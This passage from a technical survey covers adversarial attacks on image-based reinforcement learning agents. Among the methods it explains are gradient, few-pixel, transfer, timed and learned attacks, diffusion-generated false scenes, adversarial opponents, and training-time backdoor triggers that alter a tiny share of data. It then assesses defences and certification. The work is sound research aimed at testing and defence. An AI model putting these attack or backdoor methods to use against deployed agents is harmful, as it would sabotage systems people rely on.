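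The argument from dimension implies a large gap here too. A 42 × 42 image has 1,764 numbers, so aligned changes should have 42 times the effect of random ones of equal size. Kos and Song drew their noise evenly between zero and the maximum, so its typical variation is smaller than the maximum, and it should need a maximum of about 0.15 to match FGSM at 0.001. It did serious damage at 0.05, possibly because this noise never darkens a pixel and so brightens the whole picture as well as making it grainy. The calculation is rough, and the experiment covers one game and one training method, but the result is within a factor of about three of the prediction.

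The comparison also explains why an agent can seem robust in ordinary use. A noisy camera changes thousands of pixels at random, and the effects of these changes on the policy's output mostly cancel. A test that uses only random noise would therefore reveal almost no weakness, even when a computed change of the same size makes the policy lose.

### Three problems with the argument from dimension

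The number of inputs is not the whole explanation, because policies that receive a short list of positions and speeds instead of an image can also be vulnerable to attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives results for simulated robots controlled by such policies. The table shows scores for policies with ordinary training.

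| Robot | Largest change per input | No attack | Random noise | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |

Hopper, a one-legged robot, has only 11 inputs in its standard version. With 11 equal weights, aligned changes would have 3.3 times the effect of random ones. Random noise lowered Hopper's score by 5%, and the worst attack lowered it by 97%. Part of the difference arises because an attacker who alters every observation can push the robot steadily towards a fall, while random errors push it one way and then the other. The most damaging attacks in the table also came from attackers that had learned through practice, and a single FGSM step cannot match them.

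The changes in the table are 50 to 150 times as large as 0.001, although speed and brightness are measured in different units. An attack on an image can probably be so faint because the image has thousands of inputs. But policies with few inputs fail too, so the number of inputs can't explain why attacks work at all.

A second problem is that deep networks aren't linear. Most are linear in pieces, meaning that the output is an exact weighted sum of the inputs until a unit switches on or off, which changes the weights. Huang and colleagues justified FGSM on the grounds that these pieces are often surprisingly large. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces, and that a network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The simple sum therefore doesn't accurately describe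 what happens inside the network, even though it correctly predicts that FGSM will work and that random noise mostly won't.

Kos and Song took one Pong frame, changed it by varying amounts in the FGSM direction and in a random direction, and mapped the agent's action at each point. The map was fragmented, with different actions scattered among each other, whereas a linear policy would produce a few areas with straight borders. It stayed fragmented after they merged the actions that have the same effect. Some of the scatter may be due to chance, because the A3C agent samples its actions from a probability distribution and each point shows the most common of only seven samples.

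Hand-written visual features, like learned filters, can be vulnerable to small changes in the image. In the early linear Atari agents, each feature records whether a colour appears anywhere in a tile of the screen. These features ignore a change of 0.001 in a pixel's brightness, because the pixel still counts as the same one of the console's 128 colours. But a single pixel of the ball's colour in an empty tile switches on that tile's feature, and the agent then receives the same signal as if the ball were there. An adversary could work this out from the definition of the features, without calculating a gradient.

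### Changing only a few pixels

Huang and colleagues also tried attacks that concentrate the change on the pixels with the largest derivatives. They kept the total change the same as for FGSM with ε = 0.001, which is 0.001 × 28,224 = 28.2 units of brightness. Turning a pixel from black to white takes one unit, so the total allows about 28 such changes, an average of seven in each of the four images.

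In Pong, where the ball takes up only a pixel or two, changing seven pixels is enough to change the agent's action. In one example, the most effective change was to draw a false ball below the real one. The agent had been about to make a good move, but with the false ball in the image it missed the real one and lost the point.

For a given budget, attacks concentrated on a few pixels lowered scores more than faint changes spread over the whole image. The linear model explains the difference, since spreading the budget evenly shifts the output by 28.2 times the average weight, while concentrating it shifts the output by the sum of the 28 largest weights. These shifts are about equal only if all the weights are equal. The stronger effect of the concentrated attack suggests that a few pixels matter far more to these policies than the rest, which makes sense in a game that depends on tracking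 a ball.

Changing 28 input values did more harm than changing all 28,224, which further weakens the argument from dimension. A false ball also misreports the state, and a policy that received the ball's position as a number would also miss if somebody changed that number.

Large changes to a few pixels survive 8-bit rounding because each one spans many grey levels. A person could see them by looking closely, but there may be nobody checking the images an agent receives. They are also more practical for an adversary outside the computer, who can't adjust thousands of pixels by a thousandth but might be able to put a small bright spot in view.

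### Attacking a network without its weights

FGSM needs the network's weights, which an outsider seldom has. Huang and colleagues tested a way round this that relies on transfer, the tendency of a change that fools one network to fool others trained for the same task:

1. Train a separate policy on the same game.
2. For each image the target is about to receive, calculate the change that would mislead the separate policy.
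3. Add that change to the image and pass it to the target.

In the easier version of the attack, the adversary knew the target's training method, settings and network design, but not its random starting weights. In the harder version, the adversary didn't know the training method or settings either. For example, it attacked a DQN agent with image changes calculated for an A3C agent.

The attacks got weaker as the adversary knew less, but changes calculated against an agent trained by a different method still lowered scores considerably in most games, especially at larger values of ε. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives an agent only a little protection against adversaries who can train their own agent on the same game. Doing so is easy for Atari games but harder for a robot in a private factory.

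Attacks that changed only a few pixels transferred best. For most combinations of game and training method, they did nearly as much damage when designed on a network trained with a different method as when the attacker had full access to the target network. A few changed pixels can look like a ball, and any network that has learned to play Pong has to respond to that, whereas a pattern of faint changes depends on the exact weights of one network.

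Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in *ARB4WM* using four versions of Dreamer, the agent that learns inside a world model. On a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, they calculated image changes for one version and applied them to the other three. The adversary's choice of practice network mattered here. Averaged over ε from 0 to 0.16, the attacked versions fell short of the maximum score by about 76% when the changes came from one version and by about 55% when they came from another. These figures cover a single task and include any points the agents would have missed without an attack.

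### Are newer agents harder to fool?

The 2017 experiments used small agents that are now old. Three studies from 2026 tested newer agents, mostly ones with world models. All three found the agents vulnerable, but used larger changes than Huang and colleagues did.

Zhang and colleagues ran their four Dreamer agents on 20 simulated control tasks, half from the DeepMind Control Suite and half with a robot arm. They attacked the agents with FGSM and a stronger version that takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the derivatives after each. They measured the average score over a range of values of ε, as a fraction of the maximum. On the Control Suite, the agents scored between 0.60 and 0.82 with random noise. When the attack made each image disagree with what the world model had predicted, they scored between 0.30 and 0.42.

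This attack was the most damaging of the five tested in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task. An attack that lowered the critic's estimate of the current state's value was the most damaging in 32. A trained Dreamer agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, but the policy and the critic share the same latent state, so a change that corrupts one presumably corrupts the other.

In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3 in 26 Atari games. Their program tries different attack methods, limits and numbers of steps, and concentrates on the combinations that work best. The table gives the best attack it found for each of six games. The loss is the fall in score divided by one more than the score without an attack, to avoid dividing by zero.

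| Game | Limit, in grey levels | Actions changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | 32% | 197% |
| Q*bert | 8 | 57% | 97% |
| Breakout | 10 | 48% | 88% |
| Alien | 20 | 68% | 67% |
| Seaquest | 10 | 65% | 28% |
| Freeway | 10 | 52% | 0% |

The loss in Pong is above 100% because scores there can be negative. The agent's score fell from about 20 points to −21, the worst possible result, although the attack changed only a third of its actions. In Seaquest the attack changed two-thirds of the actions and did much less harm. The number of changed actions is therefore a poor measure of the harm an attack does, which depends on which actions change and whether the agent has time to recover. The zero for Freeway probably means that the agent never scored there, since none of the attacks made any difference.

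Guo and colleagues report an average loss in score of 103%, but a 715% loss on Private Eye raises that figure. The median, about 81%, better describes a typical game. On control tasks, they also tried placing random square patches on the image, an attack that doesn't use the network's derivatives. It was usually much weaker than the attacks that do. On a task where a cart had to swing up a pole, it lowered the agent's score by 7%, compared with 76% for the best attack that used derivatives.

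The best attacks on Atari were limited to changes of 8 to 26 grey levels, or 0.03 to 0.10. That is 30 to 100 times the 0.001 that was enough against many of the 2017 agents. This doesn't show that DreamerV3 is 30 times as robust, because the program searched for the most harmful attack, not the faintest, and its limits started at two grey levels. None of these three studies tested a change as small as 0.001, so they don't show whether newer agents resist the faintest attacks any better than DQN did. However, changes of whole grey levels survive in a stored image, so these attacks don't require access to the network's input.

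In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) altered an image so that the encoder's output came as close as possible to its output for a different scene, chosen by the attacker. The world model then makes its predictions from the wrong starting point. They tested the attack on r2Dreamer, one of the four agents in Zhang and colleagues' study, with a limit of 16 grey levels. On the reaching task, before the attack, the model correctly predicted a return of 18.6 for the plan that suited the real scene and 6.0 for a plan that suited the false one. After the attack, it predicted 2.6 for the right plan and 11.1 for the wrong one. It ranked the wrong plan higher in 90% of the reaching trials, and in 63% and 77% of trials on two other tasks. In a simple task, a change of only two grey levels moved another system's encoding of the image, that of Le World Model,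 much closer to the attacker's scene than to the real one.

Dino World Model, one of the systems tested, receives the true state as well as the image. It was more resistant than the others when the attacker tried to make it act on a particular false scene, probably because the true state conflicted with the altered image. When the attacker instead pushed the encoding as far as possible from the correct one, the true state gave little protection, and the system's plans usually failed.

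## Attacks through timing, the scene and the training process

Huang and colleagues' attack handles each image separately. But an agent's mistake can change the images it receives next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph leaves its other labels unchanged. If an agent moves its paddle the wrong way, the next screen shows the paddle in a different place, and the agent has to play on from there.

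*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. An agent crosses a grid to reach a target worth 1 point, and loses a point whenever it steps on a trap. It looks up its actions in a table, so there is no neural network to attack. The attacker can only replace the agent's observed position with one a single square away from the true position. Each action is right for the observed position, but a well-chosen series of false positions keeps the agent walking into traps and prevents it from ever reaching the target. Part of an agent's weakness therefore comes from acting step by step on false information, however good its vision is.

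### Choosing when to attack

At many steps in a game, the agent's move hardly affects the outcome. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is at the far side of the screen, because the paddle has time to return. An attacker can therefore alter images only at the steps that matter, and altering fewer images makes the attack harder to notice.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the agent strongly preferred some actions over others. They measured this preference as the probability of the agent's most likely action minus that of its least likely. For DQN, they calculated the probabilities with a softmax of the Q-values, as Huang and colleagues had. When the difference passed a threshold, they altered the image to make the agent take its least likely action.

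The Q-values that Mnih and colleagues published for Pong illustrate this. As the ball approaches, every action is worth about 0.7, so the difference in probability is about zero and the attacker waits. A moment later, "up" is still worth about 0.7, but "down" is worth −0.9. With just these two actions, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, a difference of 0.66, and a single wrong action can now lose the point.

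Lin and colleagues attacked agents trained from pixels with DQN and A3C on five Atari games, changing each pixel by less than two grey levels. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game except Pong. Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially vulnerable in Pong, so which training method is more vulnerable may depend on the attack or on the individual networks.

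Kos and Song used the critic's value estimate instead, and attacked their Pong agent only when the estimate indicated that it would score soon. This altered about 120 frames per game and did much more harm than altering every tenth frame, which changed about 125. The value estimate is a cruder guide than Lin and colleagues' measure because it can be high when all the actions are equally good. Both methods require access to the estimates of the agent or a similar one.

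Kos and Song also calculated a new change only every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine. This worked as well as calculating a new one for every frame, presumably because successive frames are similar. An attacker with limited computing time can therefore still alter every frame.

### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, aims to bring the agent to a target situation. The attacker trains a network to predict future screens from a series of actions, and uses it to search for actions that lead to the target. The attacker then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first of these actions. After each step, the attacker plans again based on what happened, so one failed step doesn't ruin the attack.

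The attack reached its target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

These targets were situations that random play had reached from the same starting point, so the agent could reach them, but they weren't necessarily harmful. Lin and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the final image was close enough to the target image. In Pong, the ball is so small that two images can be close even when the ball is in the wrong place. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent over dozens of steps, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could cause a specific accident.

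### Attackers that learn by practice

Choosing the most harmful series of changes is a reinforcement learning problem. At each step the attacker observes the true state, chooses a change to the agent's input, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent has finished training, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed part of the environment. A change that doesn't lower the agent's reward immediately but makes the agent fall two seconds later gives the attacker a high return, so the attacker can discover it by trial and error.

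Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained attackers this way, in a method that later researchers call SA-RL. It doesn't need the agent's weights, but the attacker has to run the agent many times while altering its input. They tested it on simulated robots that receive positions and speeds, not images. The four-legged Ant normally scored 5,687. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, meaning the robot barely moved. SA-RL reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk in the wrong direction.

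Images make the attacker's problem much larger. Ant's input has 111 numbers, while DQN's has 28,224, and SA-RL must learn what to do with each one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack that splits this work in two. A "director" learns which action to make the agent take next, and an "actor" uses the agent's weights to calculate an image change that produces that action. The director has far less to learn because it chooses from at most 18 actions in an Atari game. However, the attacker needs access to the agent's weights.

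The table shows their results for DQN agents trained from pixels. The "single-image attack" is Huang and colleagues' method of making the agent's preferred action less likely.

| Game | Limit per pixel | No attack | Random noise | Single-image attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
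| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |

In Pong, a change of a twentieth of a grey level turned a perfect score into the worst possible one. An attacker needs access to the network's input to make a change this faint. The SA-RL attack did no better than random noise, although it had as many training steps as the PA-AD attack. It might do better with many more steps.

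Planning ahead doesn't always help much. In Seaquest, a single-image attack with a better search method brought the agent's score down to 2,337, almost the same as PA-AD. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that PA-AD can find the most harmful attack possible, but the proof assumes that the director learns its task perfectly and that the actor always finds the best image change, and neither is certain in practice. In a later comparison on Breakout, the much simpler FGSM did more damage than PA-AD, leaving a DQN agent with 34 points rather than 46.

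That comparison comes from He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, AAT, bases each change on a record of earlier images, actions and changes. It learns from recordings of previous attacks, including mediocre ones, by favouring the changes that did the most harm. Once trained, it produces each change in a single run of its network.

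The table shows some of their results for Breakout agents trained from pixels. In the black-box tests, the attacker practised on a substitute agent.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, white-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 427 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | 41 | 130 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | 66 | 100 |
| TSGE, another learned attack | 6.4 | 44 | 34 | 89 |
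| AAT | 6.6 | 28 | 6.9 | 20 |

AAT's lead over other attacks is clearest when the attacker has no access to the target's weights. When the attacker had access, TSGE did slightly better against DQN. He et al. report that AAT's overall advantage over earlier learned attacks is only about 3%.

AAT's success has been credited partly to the links between successive changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' analysis gives reason for caution, because if a fixed agent reacts only to its current input, the most harmful change depends only on the current state and a record of past changes adds nothing. But an attacker that sees only images lacks the full state, so the record may help it infer what the images don't show. The record may also just make the attack easier to learn.

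### Changing what the image shows

The attacks described so far all make small changes to pixel values, and a person would still see the true scene in the altered image. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the image with a realistic picture of a different scene. In one example, a car approaches a crossing where people are walking. The altered image shows the crossing empty, so driving on is the right response to what the agent sees.

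SHIFT generates images with a diffusion model similar to DIAMOND's world model. The model first learns from normal play what the next image usually looks like. During the attack, SHIFT steers the model towards images that make the agent choose an action that is bad for the true scene. A second network, trained only on normal images, helps keep the generated images realistic.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from what really happened and changes details, such as removing a pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues from the false images the agent has seen, building up an imaginary journey. It might show the car past a crossing that the car has not yet reached.

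The researchers tested image-based DQN agents in Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. The table gives average scores over ten runs when SHIFT attacked the agent at every step or at the most important 25% of steps.

| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
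| Freeway | 34 | 1 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Doom | 75 | −354 | 55 | −318 | −326 |
| AirSim | 40 | 10 | 21 | 6 | 10 |

The two 25% columns mean different things. On the remaining steps, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true image, while SHIFT-I keeps showing generated images so that the sequence stays consistent, but stops steering them towards bad actions. SHIFT-I therefore replaces every image, unlike Lin and colleagues' timed attack. This probably explains why SHIFT-I still ruins the agent's play in Doom at 25%, while SHIFT-O does little harm.

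To use SHIFT, an attacker must know the policy and any defences, see the true state in real time, and be able to replace the images before they reach the agent. The attacker also needs a separate diffusion model for each environment.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off. An attacker wants the false image to change the meaning of the scene, follow naturally from what the agent saw before, and stay close to the truth. Current attacks achieve at most two of these. Tiny pixel changes keep the image consistent with earlier ones and close to the truth, but they don't change the scene's meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the truth, but a sudden change, such as a pedestrian vanishing between two images, is suspicious. SHIFT-I produces false images that are consistent with one another, but a single genuine image would expose the attack.

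### Objects and opponents

An attacker who can't alter the agent's images directly may still be able to change what is in front of the camera. This attack is harder in one respect, because a painted pattern can't change with every frame.

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes patterns for objects near the road that, in simulation, steered an image-based driving policy towards an outcome the attacker had chosen, such as parking when it should have driven on. The attacker needed a learned model of how the car and its surroundings behave, much as the enchanting attack needs a model of the game. The pattern stays the same throughout the attack, so the attacker does all the planning before the car arrives.

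The effect of a change to the scene also depends on what the policy receives as input. The policy in Geles and colleagues' racing drone receives the output of a network that finds the gates, so a sticker on a wall would affect the drone only if that network mistook it for part of a gate or missed a real gate because of it.

Another player can attack an agent without altering anything. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated two-player contests between robots, including humanoids that wrestle, take penalty kicks or try to run past each other. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers then fixed the victim's policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. As in SA-RL, the victim becomes part of the attacker's environment, but here the attacker can act only by moving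 its own body.

The new opponents learned to win with less than 3% as much training as the victims, often without playing the game well in the ordinary sense. In the running contest, the blocker could win by collapsing in an odd position, after which the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim did much better. Seeing the opponent's movements evidently harmed the victim's play, because its training had not covered such situations.

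These agents received joint positions, speeds and contact forces, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works on agents that rely on camera images. The testers who learned to beat Jaderberg and colleagues' image-based Capture the Flag agents also exploited fixed opponents, but they used good strategy rather than strange behaviour. Of all these attacks, playing as a hostile opponent requires the least access, since anyone who can play against an agent can look for its weaknesses.

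### Triggers planted during training

An attacker with access to the training process can build a weakness into the agent. This is usually a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent sees a particular signal, called the trigger. In an Atari game, the trigger could be a small grey square in a corner of the screen.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) tested backdoor attacks on Atari agents. The attacker adds a square to a few training images and changes the rewards on those steps, so that one chosen action earns a high reward and the others a low one. The network learns to play normally when there is no square and to take the chosen action when there is one. In another version, the square makes the agent act at random.

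Altering 0.025% of the training data was enough. For an agent that trains for 50 million steps, as DQN did, this would be 12,500 steps. So few can be enough because the backdoor is in effect a shortcut planted on purpose. The square always looks the same and always predicts the reward, which makes it far easier to learn than anything else in the game.

The trained agents played about as well as clean ones until the square appeared, and then their scores fell sharply. Ordinary tests can't reveal the problem, because the square never appears in normal play. The CoinRun agents' fault also stayed hidden in ordinary tests until researchers moved the coin.

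Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) altered even fewer steps in *BadRL* by planting triggers only where a wrong action would do the most damage. This applies the idea behind the timed attacks to training. They report large drops in score after altering 0.003% of training steps, which would be 1,500 out of 50 million.

The attacker needs access twice, first to alter the training data and later to show the agent the trigger. Altering the data is plausible when a company pays someone else to train its agent or downloads a trained network. Showing the trigger is easy if it is an object that anyone can place in front of a camera, but a square at a fixed position in the image requires access to the video.

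Rewards can also be exposed to attack. Javed and colleagues' joystick robot uses its camera to read its reward from a marker beside the game. Someone who covered or replaced that marker during training could change what the robot learns without touching its software, although the experiments didn't test this.

### Evidence from the physical world

All the attacks on agents described here, including those on cars and robots, took place in simulators or game emulators. Physical demonstrations have mostly targeted networks that recognise objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misclassified it as the sign they had chosen in advance in 84.8% of the video frames.

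This shows that a pattern can fool a network despite changes in distance and angle, but not how a driving agent would respond. A few misclassified frames might make no difference if the agent recognises the sign in time, or they might cause an accident if they come when it has to brake.

The strongest simulated attacks would be difficult to carry out on a real machine. PA-AD and SHIFT have to intercept each image, calculate a change and pass on the altered image before the agent acts. Lee and colleagues' racing agent acts ten times a second, so an attacker would have at most a tenth of a second to do this. PA-AD's changes are also too faint to survive in a stored image. Stickers, strange opponents and planted triggers avoid these difficulties because the attacker does the hard calculations in advance.

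None of these studies documents a real attack on a deployed agent that learned control from pixels. This is only weak evidence of safety, because most such agents still work in games and laboratories, where outsiders have little reason to attack them.

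## Testing an agent's robustness and defending it

A defence can look strong when it is tested only against weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the SA-RL attack, tried six attacks on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot trained with a defence. The robot normally scored 4,487. It scored about 4,870 under random noise and under an attack guided by a critic, so a tester who tried only those two would have concluded that the robot was immune. Three other attacks lowered the score to between 3,668 and 3,928, and SA-RL lowered it to 2,908.

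### A test procedure

1. State what the attacker can alter, by how much and with what knowledge of the agent. If the attacker edits stored images, the limit should be at least one grey level, since smaller changes disappear when the image is saved.
2. Measure the normal return with the defence switched on, because the defence itself may lower it.
3. Add random noise of the same size, as a baseline.
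4. Run several attacks, including a learned one and one adapted to the defence.
5. Repeat the test on several separately trained agents. For each, report the normal return and the lowest return under any attack.

Testing should include at least one learned attack, because Sun, Zheng and colleagues sort the older attacks into four types and prove that each type can miss the most harmful attack. PA-AD is the natural choice for an image-based agent, since it needs the agent's weights and the developer has them.

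An adapted attack takes the defence into account. For example, if a defence rejects suspicious images, the attack should search for changes that mislead the policy without being rejected. Testers can also give each attack more computing time to see whether the agent's score keeps falling.

Reporting only the drop in score can be misleading. One Walker2d agent, trained entirely on attacked observations, scored −113 normally and about −114 under the worst attack, but it couldn't walk in either case. Robustness also varies a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. A confidence interval over the runs would be more informative.

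### Why there may be no best policy

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to include an attacker. In the resulting state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), every state s has a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent. For images, B(s) usually contains every image that differs from the true one by at most ε per pixel. The agent acts on the false observation, but the game continues from the true state.

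For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state is

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where the policy chooses its action after seeing o. In a small problem, a program can calculate these values by repeated replacement, as with the Bellman equation.

Finding the best policy is harder, as an example with three rooms shows. The agent can stay or move to the next room, with room 3 leading back to room 1. It earns a point for leaving room 1 and for each step it stays in room 2 or 3. The attacker can make any room look like any other. The table gives the value of three policies at γ = 0.99.

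| Policy | From room 1 | From room 2 | From room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave room 1, stay elsewhere (no attack) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave room 1, stay elsewhere (worst attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay (worst attack) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin at every step (worst attack) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under attack, a policy has a value of 100 in rooms 2 and 3 only if it stays whatever it sees. That policy never leaves room 1, so it does worse there than a policy that tosses a coin, which has a value of 50. No policy is best in all three rooms, so there is no optimal policy in the usual sense. Without an attacker, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't act at random.

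This result has limited scope. If the game starts in each room equally often, always staying averages 67, which is better than the coin. The proof also covers only policies that react to the current observation. In the small grid with traps, where false positions ruined the agent's play, a policy with memory almost cancelled the attack. The attacker in the example can also swap two rooms that call for different actions. Li and colleagues describe later work that allows only changes that leave the best action the same. In that case a best policy exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy.

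### Retraining and penalties

The simplest defence is to attack the agent during training and put the altered images in its replay memory. SA-DQN, from the 2020 paper, adds a penalty to DQN's loss instead:

penalty = max( highest Q-value of any other action − Q-value of the preferred action, −c )

The program calculates this difference for the allowed image that makes it largest. Suppose "up" leads on the true image, but "stay" leads by 0.2 on that altered image. The penalty is then 0.2, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The penalty has no further effect once "up" leads by at least a small constant, c, on every allowed image.

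One version of SA-DQN searches for the worst image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps like FGSM's but can miss that image. The other version calculates an upper bound on the effect of any allowed image, though this bound may overstate the worst case.

The table gives average scores over 50 games, first without an attack and then under a PGD attack that changes each pixel by at most one grey level. "Robust imitation", a method from other researchers, trains a network to copy a trained agent's actions.

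| Training | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Retraining, half the frames attacked | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Robust imitation (weaker attack) | 20 → 18 | 33 → 33 | 239 → 191 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21 → 21 | 34 → 24 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| SA-DQN with bounds | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

Retraining made the agents worse at the normal game and gave them no protection. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, retraining raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, which is still a clear loss. Each altered image is one of a vast number the attacker could use, whereas a bound covers all of them. SA-DQN's scores with bounds didn't fall any further when Zhang and colleagues increased the attack from 10 steps to 50.

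RADIAL (2021) also uses bounds. It calculates the range of Q-values that each action could have under attack and penalises overlap between the ranges. The penalty is larger when choosing the wrong action would lose more reward, so training puts little weight on separating actions that are about equally good.

Stronger attacks have since exposed limits in these methods. SA-RL cut the defended Walker2d robot's score by a third, even though the robot had trained with the same kind of penalty as SA-DQN. For image-based agents, the more serious problem is SHIFT, which replaces the image with a realistic false one. Sun, Liu and colleagues report that it breaks existing defences, and neither SA-DQN nor RADIAL provides guarantees against changes that large.

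### Certifying an action

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an image can alter the agent's action. To find one, a program works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, and under the allowed changes a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. The unit's output then lies between

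2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7

The ranges for the final Q-values are usually wider than the true ones. Two units that depend on the same pixel often can't both be at their extremes, and this simple calculation ignores that.

Suppose the calculation shows that each Q-value changes by at most 40 per unit of ε, and that the best action leads by 0.5. At worst, the best action's value falls by 40ε while the runner-up's rises by 40ε. The lead disappears when 80ε = 0.5, so the certified radius is

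0.5 / (2 × 40) = 0.00625

This radius is about 1.6 grey levels, so the agent will choose the same action after any change of one grey level. If the lead were only 0.05, the radius would be 0.000625, or about a sixth of a grey level. Leads that small are common in Atari games.

With pixel changes limited to one grey level, SA-DQN with bounds had certificates for every action it took in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of its actions in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. The version trained with PGD had none, yet it scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attack, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. Similarly, the attacks in Road Runner didn't change the score of the version with bounds, although more than half of its actions were uncertified.

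### From certified actions to certified returns

Certifying most of an agent's actions doesn't guarantee its return, which is what a developer cares about. If the attacker can change one uncertified action, the game may continue through screens that the test never visited. In Bank Heist, 1.6% of actions were uncertified, which would be 16 in a game of 1,000 decisions. Even with only two possible actions at each of those 16, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible games, and each may contain further uncertified actions.

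In Pong, where every action was certified, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee the score for the games they had played. They consider a certified return impossible for most tasks. They do prove a general limit on the loss of return,

loss ≤ 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × largest reward × D

where D is the largest difference that an attack can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99 with rewards of at most 1, the limit is about 19,800 × D. The return itself can't exceed 100, so the limit is useful only if D is below about 0.005. For DQN, which always takes its top action, D is 0 if no action can change and 1 otherwise. The theorem gives a reason to penalise changes of action, but it rarely gives a useful guarantee.

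CROP, a method from 2021, averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of each image. These averages change slowly as the image changes, which gives each action a certified radius, meaning a size of image change within which the agent's choice provably stays the same. One version of CROP then follows every branch of the game that an attacker could cause and reports the lowest return. This version requires a deterministic game, and the number of branches can grow very quickly.

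Policy smoothing adds random noise to every image the agent receives and certifies the result of the whole game. If the agent reaches a chosen score with probability p when there is no attack, then under attack the probability is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is the total size of the attack, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes over the whole game. Changing all 7,056 pixels of one image by one grey level gives B = 84/255 = 0.33. With σ = 0.2 and p = 99%, the guaranteed probability falls to 75%. If the attacker changes ten images by the same amount, B is 1.04 and the guaranteed probability falls to 0.2%. Policy smoothing therefore guarantees little against an attacker who can alter every image. The agent also has to play well despite noise of about 50 grey levels.

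### Training against the worst case

Penalties make an agent's actions steadier, but they don't teach it to avoid situations where a mistake would be disastrous. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. An agent that sees clearly should take the short bridge, but in fog the wide one may be better.

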